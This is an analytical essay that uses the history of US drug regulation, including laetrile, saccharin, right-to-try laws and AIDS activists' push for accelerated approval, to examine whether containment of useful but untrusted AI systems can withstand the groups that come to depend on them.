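# Whether restrictions on AI survive the people who depend on it: evidence from drug regulation

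## What containment and dependence mean, and how drug regulation works

Governments and companies often limit the use of a product that does good but that nobody has shown to be safe. Can such a limit last once many people rely on the product? Drug regulators have faced this question many times, and their record is much longer than that of AI developers and regulators, who have faced it only recently. The AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy, has described the American drug approval process step by step to draw lessons for AI.

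A *useful but untrusted system* has real benefits, but the evidence does not show that it is safe without limits. *Containment* is any limit an authority keeps on who may use such a system, for what, or with which safeguards, because nobody has established that the system is safe. Examples include cutting a computer off from the internet and selling a drug only by prescription. For an AI model, containment may mean *trusted access*, where the developer releases the model or its riskier abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It may also mean *safeguards*, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. People *depend* on a product when losing it would deprive them of something they cannot easily replace. A *constituency* is a group of people or organizations that benefit from a product and act together to get or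 keep access to it. *Erosion* is the weakening of a restriction by exemption, delay, reversal or non-enforcement, without new evidence of safety.

For example, a town council practises containment when it bars heavy lorries from an old road bridge until engineers have inspected it. The hauliers and shopkeepers who campaign together against the ban, because they want the short cut back, are a constituency. If the council then exempts delivery lorries and stops fining the rest before any engineer has inspected the bridge, that is erosion. If an engineer had inspected the bridge and found it sound, the council would have been right to lift the ban, and some restrictions on drugs have ended that way.

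### The American approval sequence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The company that wants to sell the drug, called the sponsor, must produce the evidence for approval.

A drug's developer begins with laboratory and animal studies, then files an investigational new drug application for permission to test the compound in people. FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes this filing as technically a request for an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. The agency has 30 days to object. If it does, it imposes a clinical hold, which delays a trial or stops one already under way. An ethics board at the hospital or research institution must also approve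 the study.

Trials in people then run in three phases. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, side effects | About 33% |
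| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | About 25–30% |

At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all the stages. Most compounds that look promising at the start therefore fail, which matters when patients ask for a drug based on early results.

Sponsors have had to prove more over time, usually because of a disaster. The 1938 Act followed the deaths of more than a hundred people from a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide, as the AI Now Institute recounts, and it required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the manufacturer could start selling. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere later gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of those women's children had shortened or missing limbs. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments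 Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, refused to approve the drug for the American market because the safety data were inadequate. But the company had already given it to 1,200 American physicians, and investigators linked it to 17 births of deformed infants in the country.

Congress responded in October 1962 with amendments that both houses passed unanimously. From then on, the sponsor had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defines, in a passage quoted by a federal court in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.

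For decades the FDA usually read that phrase as requiring two successful trials, because under the conventional threshold a useless drug has about a 1-in-40 chance of seeming to work in any one trial, and about a 1-in-1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders made one trial plus supporting evidence the default (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Approval on a single main trial was already common. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had reached the market that way, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive.

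Once the application is in, FDA physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each write an evaluation of it, and they often rerun the sponsor's analyses. The target for a standard review is about ten months, or six for a drug with priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The work depends on having enough reviewers, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes an agency still short-handed after a mass departure of staff in 2025.

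For some drugs the FDA also convenes an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who discuss the evidence and vote in public. The vote is not binding, but the agency usually follows it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committees are not always cautious. In July 2026 one narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, small protein-like compounds, despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits or safety (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

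A senior official then signs an approval or a refusal, which the agency calls a complete response letter. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* counts 19 such letters in 2025, for 18 novel drugs. The FDA can also approve a drug with conditions. It can require further studies after approval, or impose *restricted distribution*, which limits the drug to registered prescribers, pharmacies and patients and requires monitoring. It can also grant accelerated approval based on early evidence such as a *surrogate endpoint* (a measurement, such as a protein level, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive). The sponsor must then run a *confirmatory trial*, which has to show a real benefit.

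### After approval the default changes sides

Clinical trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 75% chance of missing it entirely. FDA's *Step 5* acknowledges that complete knowledge of a drug's safety is impossible at approval, so the agency continues to monitor drugs afterward. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and doctors and patients may also report them. The FDA received 1.2 million new reports in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. These reports are hard to interpret because they do not show how many people took the drug or whether it caused the harm.

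The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but only after notifying the sponsor and offering a hearing. The grounds include new evidence that the drug is unsafe and a finding that substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately, which requires an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the Secretary may not delegate that power to the FDA. Under § 314.150 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the agency may ask the sponsor to waive the hearing and take the drug off the market voluntarily. This avoids a long proceeding, but the sponsor can refuse and insist on the hearing.

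Under these rules, a drug stays off the market while people argue about whether to approve it. Once approved, it stays on the market while they argue about whether to withdraw it, and more patients may come to rely on it in the meantime. Under a *time-limited authorisation*, a permission that ends on a set date unless the authority renews it, delaying the decision past that date would take the drug off the market.

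The European Union splits drug approval between two bodies. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), known as the CHMP, judges the science, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, bases its decision on the committee's report, according to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Our Involvement in the CHMP*. The binding decision usually follows within 67 days of the committee's opinion, according to Citeline's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*. This is why EMA (2026) announced that its committee had "recommended", rather than approved, five medicines in March. The division lets the public see when the Commission departs from the scientists' opinion. In the United States one agency does both jobs, so a disagreement between reviewers and their superiors may stay inside the agency for some time.

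### Two errors, and who sees the victims

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to be harmful or useless, or withhold one that would have helped. Critics accuse the FDA of both. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) attacks the agency for delays and denials, but acknowledges that others find it far too permissive.

Evidence of the second error is decades old. At a time when approval took 20 months on average, *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that other countries had approved some important drugs sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs each year by about 60 per cent, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* used his estimate to argue against tighter rules. That figure alone cannot settle the matter, because a law that requires proof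 of effectiveness should keep some drugs out, and the figure doesn't show how many of the missing ones worked.

An example with invented numbers shows how the errors trade off. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year. A new drug has a 60 per cent chance of preventing 300 of those deaths each year and a 40 per cent chance of causing 200 extra deaths each year. One more year of testing would show which. The table counts lives saved or lost compared with waiting for that result.

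| Choice | If the drug works | If the drug harms | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve now, withdraw at once if the result is bad | +300 | −200 | +100 |
| Approve now, withdraw three years late | +300 | −800 | −140 |

On these figures, early approval is the better choice if the regulator can withdraw the drug when unfavorable results arrive. If withdrawal comes more than 15 months late, waiting would have been better. The case for early access therefore depends partly on predicting whether the regulator will still be politically able to withdraw the drug from people who are already taking it.

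The victims of one error can be easier to identify than the victims of the other. If the regulator delays a drug that would have worked, 300 people die of a disease that was already killing a thousand a year, and nobody can tell which 300 the drug would have saved. Thalidomide's victims were unmistakable because their injuries were rare and visible at birth. Whether regulators fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one depends on the injury. If thalidomide had caused a few extra heart attacks among the elderly, its victims might have gone unnoticed. Patients who die after taking a useless drug are also hard to identify, because they look much like patients who die untreated. Patients who organise to demand a drug make the victims of delay more visible, because they can identify themselves while they are still alive.

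### Who organises

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups campaign for their interests and others don't. Every member of a group shares in what it wins, including those who didn't help. Let the total gain be G, one member's share of it s, and the cost of campaigning C. A self-interested member has reason to act alone only if s × G is greater than C. This may hold in a small group with a lot at stake. In a very large group s is tiny, so everyone waits for someone else to campaign.

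Suppose the invented drug costs insurers $200 million a year, spread over 100 million policyholders. Each policyholder pays $2 a year, too little to justify a trip to Washington. The sponsor would receive the whole $200 million, and each patient's survival may depend on the drug.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and burdens fall on a few people or on many. When a policy benefits a few and burdens many people slightly, he expected the organised few to get their way most of the time. He thought a policy that benefits many people slightly at the expense of a few needed a champion, often helped by a scandal. The 1962 amendments fit this second pattern well. Senator Estes Kefauver had led hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but Congress passed his bill only after the thalidomide scandal.

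Patients can be on either side of this divide. Families facing a rare fatal disease are few, have a life at stake, and often know one another through clinics and foundations. The people a poorly tested drug will harm are scattered, and most do not yet know they will take it. The same person may belong to both groups, wanting a drug now and wanting to know in five years which of several drugs works. Others have to speak for the scattered group, as the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills did in 2026 when it called for rigorous and consistent approval standards.

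### Where a constituency can press

Opponents of an FDA restriction can turn to the courts or to Congress. The Supreme Court noted in a 1973 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that the 1938 Act already let judges review FDA orders refusing or suspending a drug application. Every five years, the law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies needs renewal, and legislators have used renewals to change other rules.

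Pressure can also be directed at the FDA's leaders or at officials who can overrule them. In 2011 the Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overrode an FDA decision to make emergency contraception more widely available. Her intervention kept a restriction in place, but the same power can remove one. The FDA's leaders can also change quickly. When the health department named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, she became the third person to lead the agency since May (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

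A constituency can urge the sponsor to apply for approval, or to insist on its hearing when the FDA wants to take a drug off the market. It can also go to the press. Journalists' exposés of dangerous patent medicines helped bring about the first federal drug law in 1906, while coverage of a dying patient can add to pressure to loosen restrictions.

The remaining route is to bypass a restriction that stays in force. The Heritage Foundation described patients who travelled abroad for drugs they could not get at home. Imports also bypass restrictions, on a larger scale. In September 2025 the FDA issued an alert allowing border officials to detain bulk ingredients for GLP-1 drugs, the popular diabetes and weight-loss medicines, without first examining the shipment.

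## Laetrile, saccharin and the claimed right to untested treatment

In the 1970s American cancer patients used almost all of these routes to get laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels. Its promoters sold it as a cancer treatment but never gave the FDA the evidence of effectiveness that the 1962 amendments required. By 1978 more than 70,000 people in the United States had reportedly taken it, according to the National Cancer Institute. The historian James Harvey Young judged that no other unorthodox health product in American history had caused so much public furor.

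### How laetrile won a following

Laetrile is a purified form of amygdalin, a chemical that can release cyanide when it breaks down. Ernst Krebs, a California doctor, and his son of the same name began giving it to cancer patients in the early 1950s. They argued that tumours contain an enzyme that frees the cyanide, while healthy tissue contains another that makes it harmless. According to *The Rise and Fall of Laetrile*, a hostile but detailed history by the physician Benjamin Wilson, promoters first said that laetrile cured cancer, then that it controlled the disease. Later they called it a vitamin, "B17", and blamed cancer on a lack of it, perhaps hoping that a vitamin would escape the rules for new drugs.

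In 1970 a foundation that promoted laetrile applied to the FDA to test it in people. The FDA gave its routine permission, but eight days later it found serious deficiencies in the application, and it withdrew the permission when the foundation did not correct them. Laetrile's supporters took the reversal as proof that the government was blocking a promising therapy.

In 1972 the California authorities raided the office of John Richardson, a general practitioner who had turned to treating cancer with laetrile, and arrested him. After the arrest, his supporters founded the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy, which set up chapters across the country and met in bookshops linked to the John Birch Society, a right-wing political group. Sellers also had a large financial stake. Richardson's laetrile practice took in $2.8 million between January 1973 and March 1976, by Wilson's account.

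The movement's most persuasive argument was that if conventional medicine had failed a patient, the government should not forbid something harmless that might help. This argument did not depend on laetrile being effective. Stuart Nightingale, an FDA official who had worked on the affair, conceded in his 1984 account, *Laetrile*, that many people who did not accept this view were sympathetic to it. Consumer groups, which might have spoken for the patients at risk, were "notably and surprisingly silent".

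But the argument assumed that the drug was harmless and that patients gave up nothing by taking it. Wilson describes two boys with very treatable cancers, Chad Green and Joseph Hofbauer, whose parents turned to laetrile. Chad's parents took him to Mexico after a Massachusetts court ruled against them, and he died there with signs of cyanide poisoning. A New York judge let Joseph's parents decide on his treatment, and Joseph died of his disease two years later.

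State legislators heard mostly from laetrile's supporters, who sent a model bill and teams of witnesses to every state. By October 1982, 24 states had passed laws favouring laetrile, most of them between 1977 and 1979. Some laws protected doctors from discipline for prescribing it, and others allowed its manufacture. Wilson puts the eventual number at 27 states but thinks the laws had little practical effect, because federal law still barred shipment between states and making the drug for a single state was impractical.

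### The affidavit scheme and the Supreme Court

Patients got their largest legal supply of laetrile through a federal court order. Glen Rutherford, a Kansas seed salesman, had a cancerous polyp in his colon and was afraid of surgery. A doctor in Tijuana gave him laetrile and also burned the polyp off, which usually cures that kind of cancer, but Rutherford credited the laetrile. He became the lead plaintiff in a suit on behalf of terminally ill cancer patients. In 1977 Luther Bohanon, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ordered the FDA to let patients import the drug if a doctor signed an affidavit that they were dying of cancer.

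The appeals court narrowed the order to injections under a doctor's supervision, but it accepted the main argument. Its judges reasoned that "safe" and "effective" have no sensible meaning for people who will die of cancer regardless of treatment.

In June 1979 a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. In *United States v. Rutherford*, Justice Marshall (1979) began with the text of the drug law, which made no exception for the dying. Legislators in 1938 and 1962 had discussed cancer specifically and wanted to protect patients from fraudulent cures. He also rejected the argument that "safe" and "effective" lose their meaning when a patient is near death. A drug can be effective without curing anyone, if it prolongs life or reduces pain as its sponsor claims. It is unsafe if its possible benefit does not outweigh the harm it may do, and even an inert drug is dangerous to a patient who gives up a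 working treatment for it.

Marshall also doubted that anyone could separate terminal patients from others, as the appeals court's ruling required. Doctors had testified that they can often identify a terminal cancer patient only in retrospect, since some very sick people respond to treatment. He argued that an exemption for dying patients would cover every drug, however toxic or useless, and listed earlier supposed cancer cures that included turpentine, coloured floodlamps and a paste made with Limburger cheese. Patients who had run out of options could still join trials, as more than 90,000 cancer patients had done in 1977. Marshall wrote that whether to create an exemption was "a question for legislative judgment, not judicial inference."

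The ruling concerned only what the statute meant. When the case went back to the appeals court, Chief Judge Seth (1980), in *Rutherford v. United States*, rejected the constitutional claim that patients have a privacy right to the treatment they want. He held that patients have a protected right to accept or refuse treatment, but the government may limit their choice of a particular medication to protect public health.

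The patients had lost on both grounds, yet the affidavit scheme continued. Nightingale reported that Bohanon dissolved his injunctions in March 1984. *Laetrile (Amygdalin, other Names)* (1987), an FDA notice to border inspectors, dates the end to March 24, 1987, after the appeals court had reversed him again. Even by the earlier date, the scheme had lasted more than four and a half years after the Supreme Court's decision.

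### What the trial found

The National Cancer Institute had meanwhile begun to look for evidence, largely because of political pressure. In 1978 it wrote to 385,000 doctors and 70,000 other health professionals, and contacted laetrile groups, asking for cases in which the drug had helped. It received 93. A panel of 12 cancer specialists reviewed the usable records, mixed with those of other patients, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They found six laetrile patients whose tumours had shrunk or disappeared. Six hand-picked successes among some 70,000 users prove very little, since a few tumours shrink unexpectedly and some patients may have had other treatment. But the institute decided they justified a proper trial.

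Some researchers objected that laetrile had failed in animals and that it was wrong to offer it to cancer patients or spend public money on it. Supporters answered that thousands of people were already taking it.

Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic led the study, in which 178 patients at four cancer centres received laetrile. They had advanced cancer for which no proven treatment existed or had worked, but most were in good physical condition, and a third had never had chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Promoters often blamed laetrile's failures on damage from those treatments, which could not explain a failure in patients who had never had them. The investigators followed the promoters' regimen as closely as they could. They injected laetrile for 21 days and then gave it as tablets, together with vitamins, pancreatic enzymes and a restricted diet.

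Moertel, Fleming and colleagues (1982), in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer*, concluded that laetrile was toxic and did not work against cancer. Of 175 patients whose results they could assess, one had a tumour that shrank, and the improvement lasted ten weeks. The cancer had grown measurably in 54 per cent by the end of the laetrile injections, and in every patient within seven months after that. Half had died within 4.8 months of starting treatment. A fifth reported some relief of symptoms, but for most of them it did not last. Blood cyanide levels stayed normal after the injections but rose after the tablets, and several patients had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or levels close to the toxic range.

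The trial had no control group, so it could not have detected a small gain in survival. But it could test whether laetrile shrinks tumours, because advanced tumours rarely shrink by themselves. If the drug shrank tumours in even one patient in twenty, the chance of seeing at most one response among 175 patients would have been about 1 in 800.

### Whether law or evidence ended the demand

The National Cancer Institute attributes the decline in laetrile's use to the Supreme Court's ruling. That is probably not the full explanation, because dying patients could still import the drug legally for years after the ruling, and several states passed laetrile laws after it. Nightingale gives more weight to the trial, which he thought had satisfied the public and the press. No state had passed a new laetrile law since the results came out. One supplier and a leading promoter sued the institute, alleging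 that the study had caused a drastic fall in demand. They had an obvious reason to blame the study, but they were in a position to know how far sales had dropped.

Evidence probably reduced demand for laetrile more than law did, but it was not the only cause. Nightingale admitted that the fad already seemed to be fading when the results appeared. The actor Steve McQueen had praised his laetrile treatment in 1980, and the press covered his death soon afterwards. Some demand has persisted. Mexican clinics still offer the drug, and American courts were jailing online sellers in the 2000s.

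Nightingale wondered whether vigorous prosecution at the start could have prevented the laetrile affair. Wilson's history gives some reason to doubt it. Federal agents first seized laetrile in 1960, California banned it as a cancer treatment in 1963, and the Krebs family faced several prosecutions, most of which ended in fines and suspended sentences. Harsher penalties might have worked better, but Richardson's arrest led to the creation of the committee. Until 1982, the government had no good human trial to show state legislatures. The promoters did not want to pay for one, and an agency other than the regulator eventually did.

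### Saccharin, where the public was largely right

At the same time, the FDA was fighting a second popular product, saccharin, with a different outcome. In March 1977 it announced a ban on saccharin, then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, after rats fed large amounts of it in Canadian studies developed bladder tumours. Officials said they had no choice because the Delaney clause, a 1958 amendment to the food and drug law, forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose.

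Dieters and diabetics were furious. FDA spokesmen had compared the rats' dose to 800 bottles of diet drink a day, which made the ban sound absurd. Toxicologists use such high doses because a substance that gives cancer to one animal in 10,000 would usually cause no cancers in a few hundred rats at ordinary doses. They then use the results to estimate the risk at lower doses. The FDA used this method to estimate that saccharin would cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year, and *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977) cited that figure in defence of the clause.

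The estimate did not calm the public. Time magazine reported that saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and calls in some congressional offices, and more than 100 members of Congress soon backed a reversal. According to American Heritage, the FDA offered in April to allow saccharin as a tablet or powder while keeping it out of prepared food and drinks, but Congress wanted more.

In November 1977 Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of existing studies. The agency could still act if new research showed a danger. The law also ordered further studies and required a label beginning "Use of this product may be hazardous to your health". Congress repeatedly extended the moratorium, and Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984) found it still in force after seven years.

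Congress had no new evidence that saccharin was safe when it delayed the ban in 1977, so the delay counts as erosion of the restriction. It was also a serious risk if the FDA's estimate of 1,200 cancer cases a year was sound, because a decade of delay would then have meant 12,000 cases.

Later research supported the dieters. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment*, a scientific review, sets out the theory that very high doses of sodium saccharin combine with protein in the urine of male rats, which is unusually salty and alkaline, to form microscopic crystals. These are toxic to the bladder, and tumours can follow as its cells multiply. Human urine has a different composition, and in 1999 the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that the rat mechanism was not relevant to people, according to California's environmental health office, OEHHA. The FDA dropped its proposed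 ban in 1991. The US government took saccharin off its list of likely carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the warning label that December.

The delisting was disputed. Makers of low-calorie products had requested the review that led to it, and in 1997 the government's scientific advisers had voted 4–3 against removing saccharin from the list. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the delisting a serious mistake and cited a human study that had linked saccharin to bladder cancer. Kenneth Olden, who directed the federal institute responsible for the list, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, that decades of use had not raised human cancer rates. He also defended the original listing as prudent, given what scientists knew at the time.

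The people who wrote to Congress about saccharin reasonably suspected that enormous doses might give misleading results, but they could not have known about the crystals in rat urine. Laetrile's supporters were just as confident, and nobody could have told the two campaigns apart by the volume of mail. Congress handled saccharin more carefully than the states handled laetrile. It allowed access with a warning, further research and an expiry date, although repeated renewals made the expiry date much less effective.

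### From laetrile to a right to try

Abigail Burroughs was a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer. Her doctor thought one of two experimental drugs might help her, but she did not qualify for the trials, and she died in 2001. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA. The Alliance asked for much less than Rutherford had. It claimed a constitutional right only for terminally ill patients with no approved options, and only to drugs that had passed phase 1 trials, which would have excluded untested remedies such as the floodlamps.

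American courts treat a right that the Constitution does not mention as fundamental only if it has deep roots in the nation's history. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the claimed right had such roots. Judge Judith Rogers reasoned that the common law had long let people defend their own lives and had made it wrong to obstruct a rescue. She added that until 1962 the federal government had not required companies to prove that a new drug worked. The FDA would therefore need a compelling reason to keep a possible cure from a dying patient.

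The full court reversed the panel in 2007, by eight votes to two. Thomas Griffith, who had dissented the year before, wrote for the majority. He wrote that American governments had regulated dangerous drugs since colonial times, and had only recently begun to require proof that drugs worked as well. He rejected the comparison with self-defence because it assumed that the drug worked, which the trials were meant to find out. Unlike a rescuer's help, which is known to be needed, a drug that has only passed phase 1 may do nothing or may kill the patient. Rogers dissented because she thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. She saw it as the right to try to save one's own life, and thought a patient facing certain death could decide which risks were worth taking.

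The high failure rate of drugs after phase 1 is relevant to this dispute but doesn't settle it, because a dying patient might reasonably accept those odds. Burroughs's case can make the odds look better in hindsight than they were, since the FDA later approved one of her two drugs for cancers like hers.

The majority had left the question to the democratic process, and in 2008 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Campaigners then turned to state legislatures, as laetrile's supporters had. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian research group in Arizona, wrote a model "right to try" bill, and Colorado passed the first such law in 2014. About forty states had one by the time Congress passed the federal Right to Try Act in 2018.

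Dying patients already had a legal route to unapproved drugs. Under *expanded access*, the FDA lets a patient who cannot join a trial take an experimental drug as treatment. The agency had allowed this informally for years before it wrote rules in 1987, when people with AIDS were demanding faster access. The new Act created a second route that does not require the agency's permission.

| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
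|---|---|---|
| Patient | Serious or life-threatening illness, no comparable treatment, no suitable trial | Life-threatening illness, approved treatments exhausted, no suitable trial |
| Drug | The FDA judges that the possible benefit justifies the risk | Has completed phase 1 and is still in development |
| Who must agree | Doctor, company, ethics board and FDA | Doctor and company |
| Reports of harm | Prompt reports of serious unexpected reactions | Yearly summary from the company |

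Supporters of the Act said it removed paperwork and delay at the worst moment of a patient's life. But the FDA was seldom the obstacle. It grants nearly all expanded access requests, can approve an emergency request by telephone, and sometimes changes the dose or the monitoring to make treatment safer. Companies are a more common barrier. They may have little of the drug to spare, or fear that a death outside their trials will count against approval. The Act addresses that fear by limiting lawsuits and restricting how the FDA may use the results, but patients still cannot compel a company to provide a drug. Recorded use has been small. The FDA's yearly summaries list only a handful of drugs, and many more patients still go through expanded access.

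Some states have since gone further. In 2023 Montana dropped the requirement that a patient be terminally ill, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that offer drugs which have passed only phase 1. Healthy people hoping to live longer may now want these drugs too, and the argument that a dying patient has nothing to lose does not apply to them. Like the old laetrile laws, Montana's law cannot authorise the shipment of an unapproved drug across state borders. How much that matters depends on whether officials choose to enforce the federal ban on such shipments.

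Patients and their supporters won before Bohanon and the 2006 panel, but higher or larger courts overruled both decisions and left any new exemption to legislators. State legislatures created exemptions for laetrile and later passed right-to-try laws. Congress refused to exempt laetrile, but it gave way on saccharin within nine months and on experimental drugs in 2018.

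## AIDS activists and the origin of accelerated approval

The expanded access rules of 1987 were an early concession to people with AIDS, who won several more over the next five years. AIDS was then almost always fatal. It destroys the immune system, and many patients died of a pneumonia that healthy people rarely get. Only one approved drug, zidovudine (AZT), acted against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS.

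AZT had reached patients quickly. A monitoring board stopped the main trial in September 1986, when 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT (Nichols, 1991, *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*). The FDA approved the drug the following March without a phase 3 trial, less than four months after the manufacturer applied. But AZT was toxic. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996) cites an estimate that at least half of eligible patients could not take it or needed a lower dose.

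Trials of other treatments were slow to start. NIAID, the federal institute for infectious diseases, had promised to enrol 1,000 patients by the beginning of 1987 but had 350 by April. Some trials also gave participants good reason to cheat. In a study of AZT in infected people without symptoms, 428 participants took a placebo and were not allowed to take drugs that might prevent the pneumonia. One man discovered that he was on the placebo and secretly began taking an unapproved drug. If enough participants do this, the trial can no longer show whether the treatment works.

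Other patients joined buyers' clubs, which imported unapproved drugs and sold them cheaply. At least ten clubs were operating in the United States by October 1987. In July 1988 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, announced that people with AIDS could import small quantities of unapproved drugs for their own use. He told a reporter that he did not want to rob dying people of hope.

The 1987 rule on expanded access, or treatment use, was stricter. It required clinical evidence that a drug "may be effective" and controlled trials that were under way or complete. Almost 20,000 patients with various diseases had obtained drugs under the rule by March 1990, according to Nichols. Activists complained that the FDA demanded nearly as much proof as for approval, so most of these drugs arrived only after the trials had ended.

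### What ACT UP demanded

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, began in New York in early 1987 and soon had chapters across the country. On October 11, 1988, about 1,500 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Some lay on the ground holding mock tombstones, and police arrested about 200 people.

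The activists wanted immediate access to any drug that had proved safe and looked effective in phase 1. They wanted the FDA to declare it unethical to run double-blind placebo trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the drug. They also wanted the agency to reject trials that barred participants from taking medicines to prevent infections.

ACT UP insisted that it wanted only a faster FDA, not drugs "without safety or efficacy", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). The demand for access after phase 1 went further than that, because most drugs that pass phase 1 later fail.

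Ten days after the protest, the FDA published a rule allowing it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2. That was almost certainly too soon for the protest to have produced the rule. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi 1991) attributes it partly to pressure from patients and partly to a deregulation task force led by Vice President George Bush. Conservatives who wanted to repeal the 1962 amendments had become the activists' sometimes awkward allies. But Jim Eigo of ACT UP told a federal committee in 1989 that his group opposed people who wanted to stop requiring any proof of effectiveness. His colleague Mark Harrington quotes the testimony in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001).

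### How patients learned to run trials

AIDS activists learned to run drug trials themselves, whereas Laetrile's promoters had left testing to the government. John James, a former computer programmer with no medical training, started the newsletter AIDS Treatment News in San Francisco and urged readers to study the research instead of relying on experts to interpret it. In New York, people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors founded the Community Research Initiative to run trials outside the university hospitals.

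In May 1987 activists asked Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, to recommend inhaled pentamidine for preventing the pneumonia. He refused because there were no data showing that it worked. The New York group and a network of San Francisco doctors then tested the drug, and the FDA approved it in 1989 based on their results. According to Epstein, the agency had never approved a drug solely on data from community-based research.

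This kind of competence got activists into the meetings where researchers planned trials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995) reports that by the mid-1990s some were full voting members of committees. Harrington joined a committee that planned federally funded HIV trials and represented patients on an FDA advisory committee. Activists pressed for trials that let participants keep taking their other medicines. They also objected that trials at university hospitals were missing many women, drug users and people of color, and in October 1989 NIAID began funding trials at community clinics and in private practices. Such changes could improve the science as well as the patients' treatment, since people who can take the medicines they need have less reason to break a trial's rules in secret.

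### The parallel track and ddI

In 1988 ACT UP proposed a *parallel track*, on which patients who could not join a trial would receive the experimental drug while the trial went on. Fauci at first feared that patients would refuse random assignment if they could get the drug elsewhere. Activists persuaded him that the track would not compete with trials for patients if it admitted only people who could not take part in one. He endorsed the idea in June 1989 without warning the FDA, the only agency with the legal power to adopt it.

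Under the policy that officials drafted, patients qualified only if they were ill or in imminent danger because of HIV and approved treatment was unsuitable or no longer working. They also qualified only if they couldn't join a trial because of its entry criteria, poor health or a hardship such as distance. Manufacturers had to start enrolling patients in phase 2 trials by the time they released the drug.

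William Schultz, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the idea but suggested asking whether the program would have let in laetrile, which might pass a safety test without any evidence that it worked. If so, he argued, something was wrong with the program.

The first drug released this way was didanosine, or ddI, which Bristol-Myers began giving away in October 1989, before officials had finished the policy. By June 1990, more than 9,000 people had received it outside trials and about 1,000 had enrolled in trials, according to Informa's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*. Counts of how many people eventually received it outside trials range from 16,000 in Harrington (1996), *Access versus Answers*, to 26,000 in David Kessler (1994), *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, a speech by Young's successor.

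Fauci's original worry had some basis. The Stanford researcher Thomas Merigan thought early access had probably delayed ddI's licensing because it began before the trials had finished enrolling patients, according to Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access Program*. The program also provided poor evidence about whether the drug worked. In March 1990 newspapers reported that its patients were dying at a much higher rate than people in the trials. The FDA and the company replied that these patients had been sicker from the start, which was probably true, but without a control group nobody could tell how much ddI had helped or harmed them.

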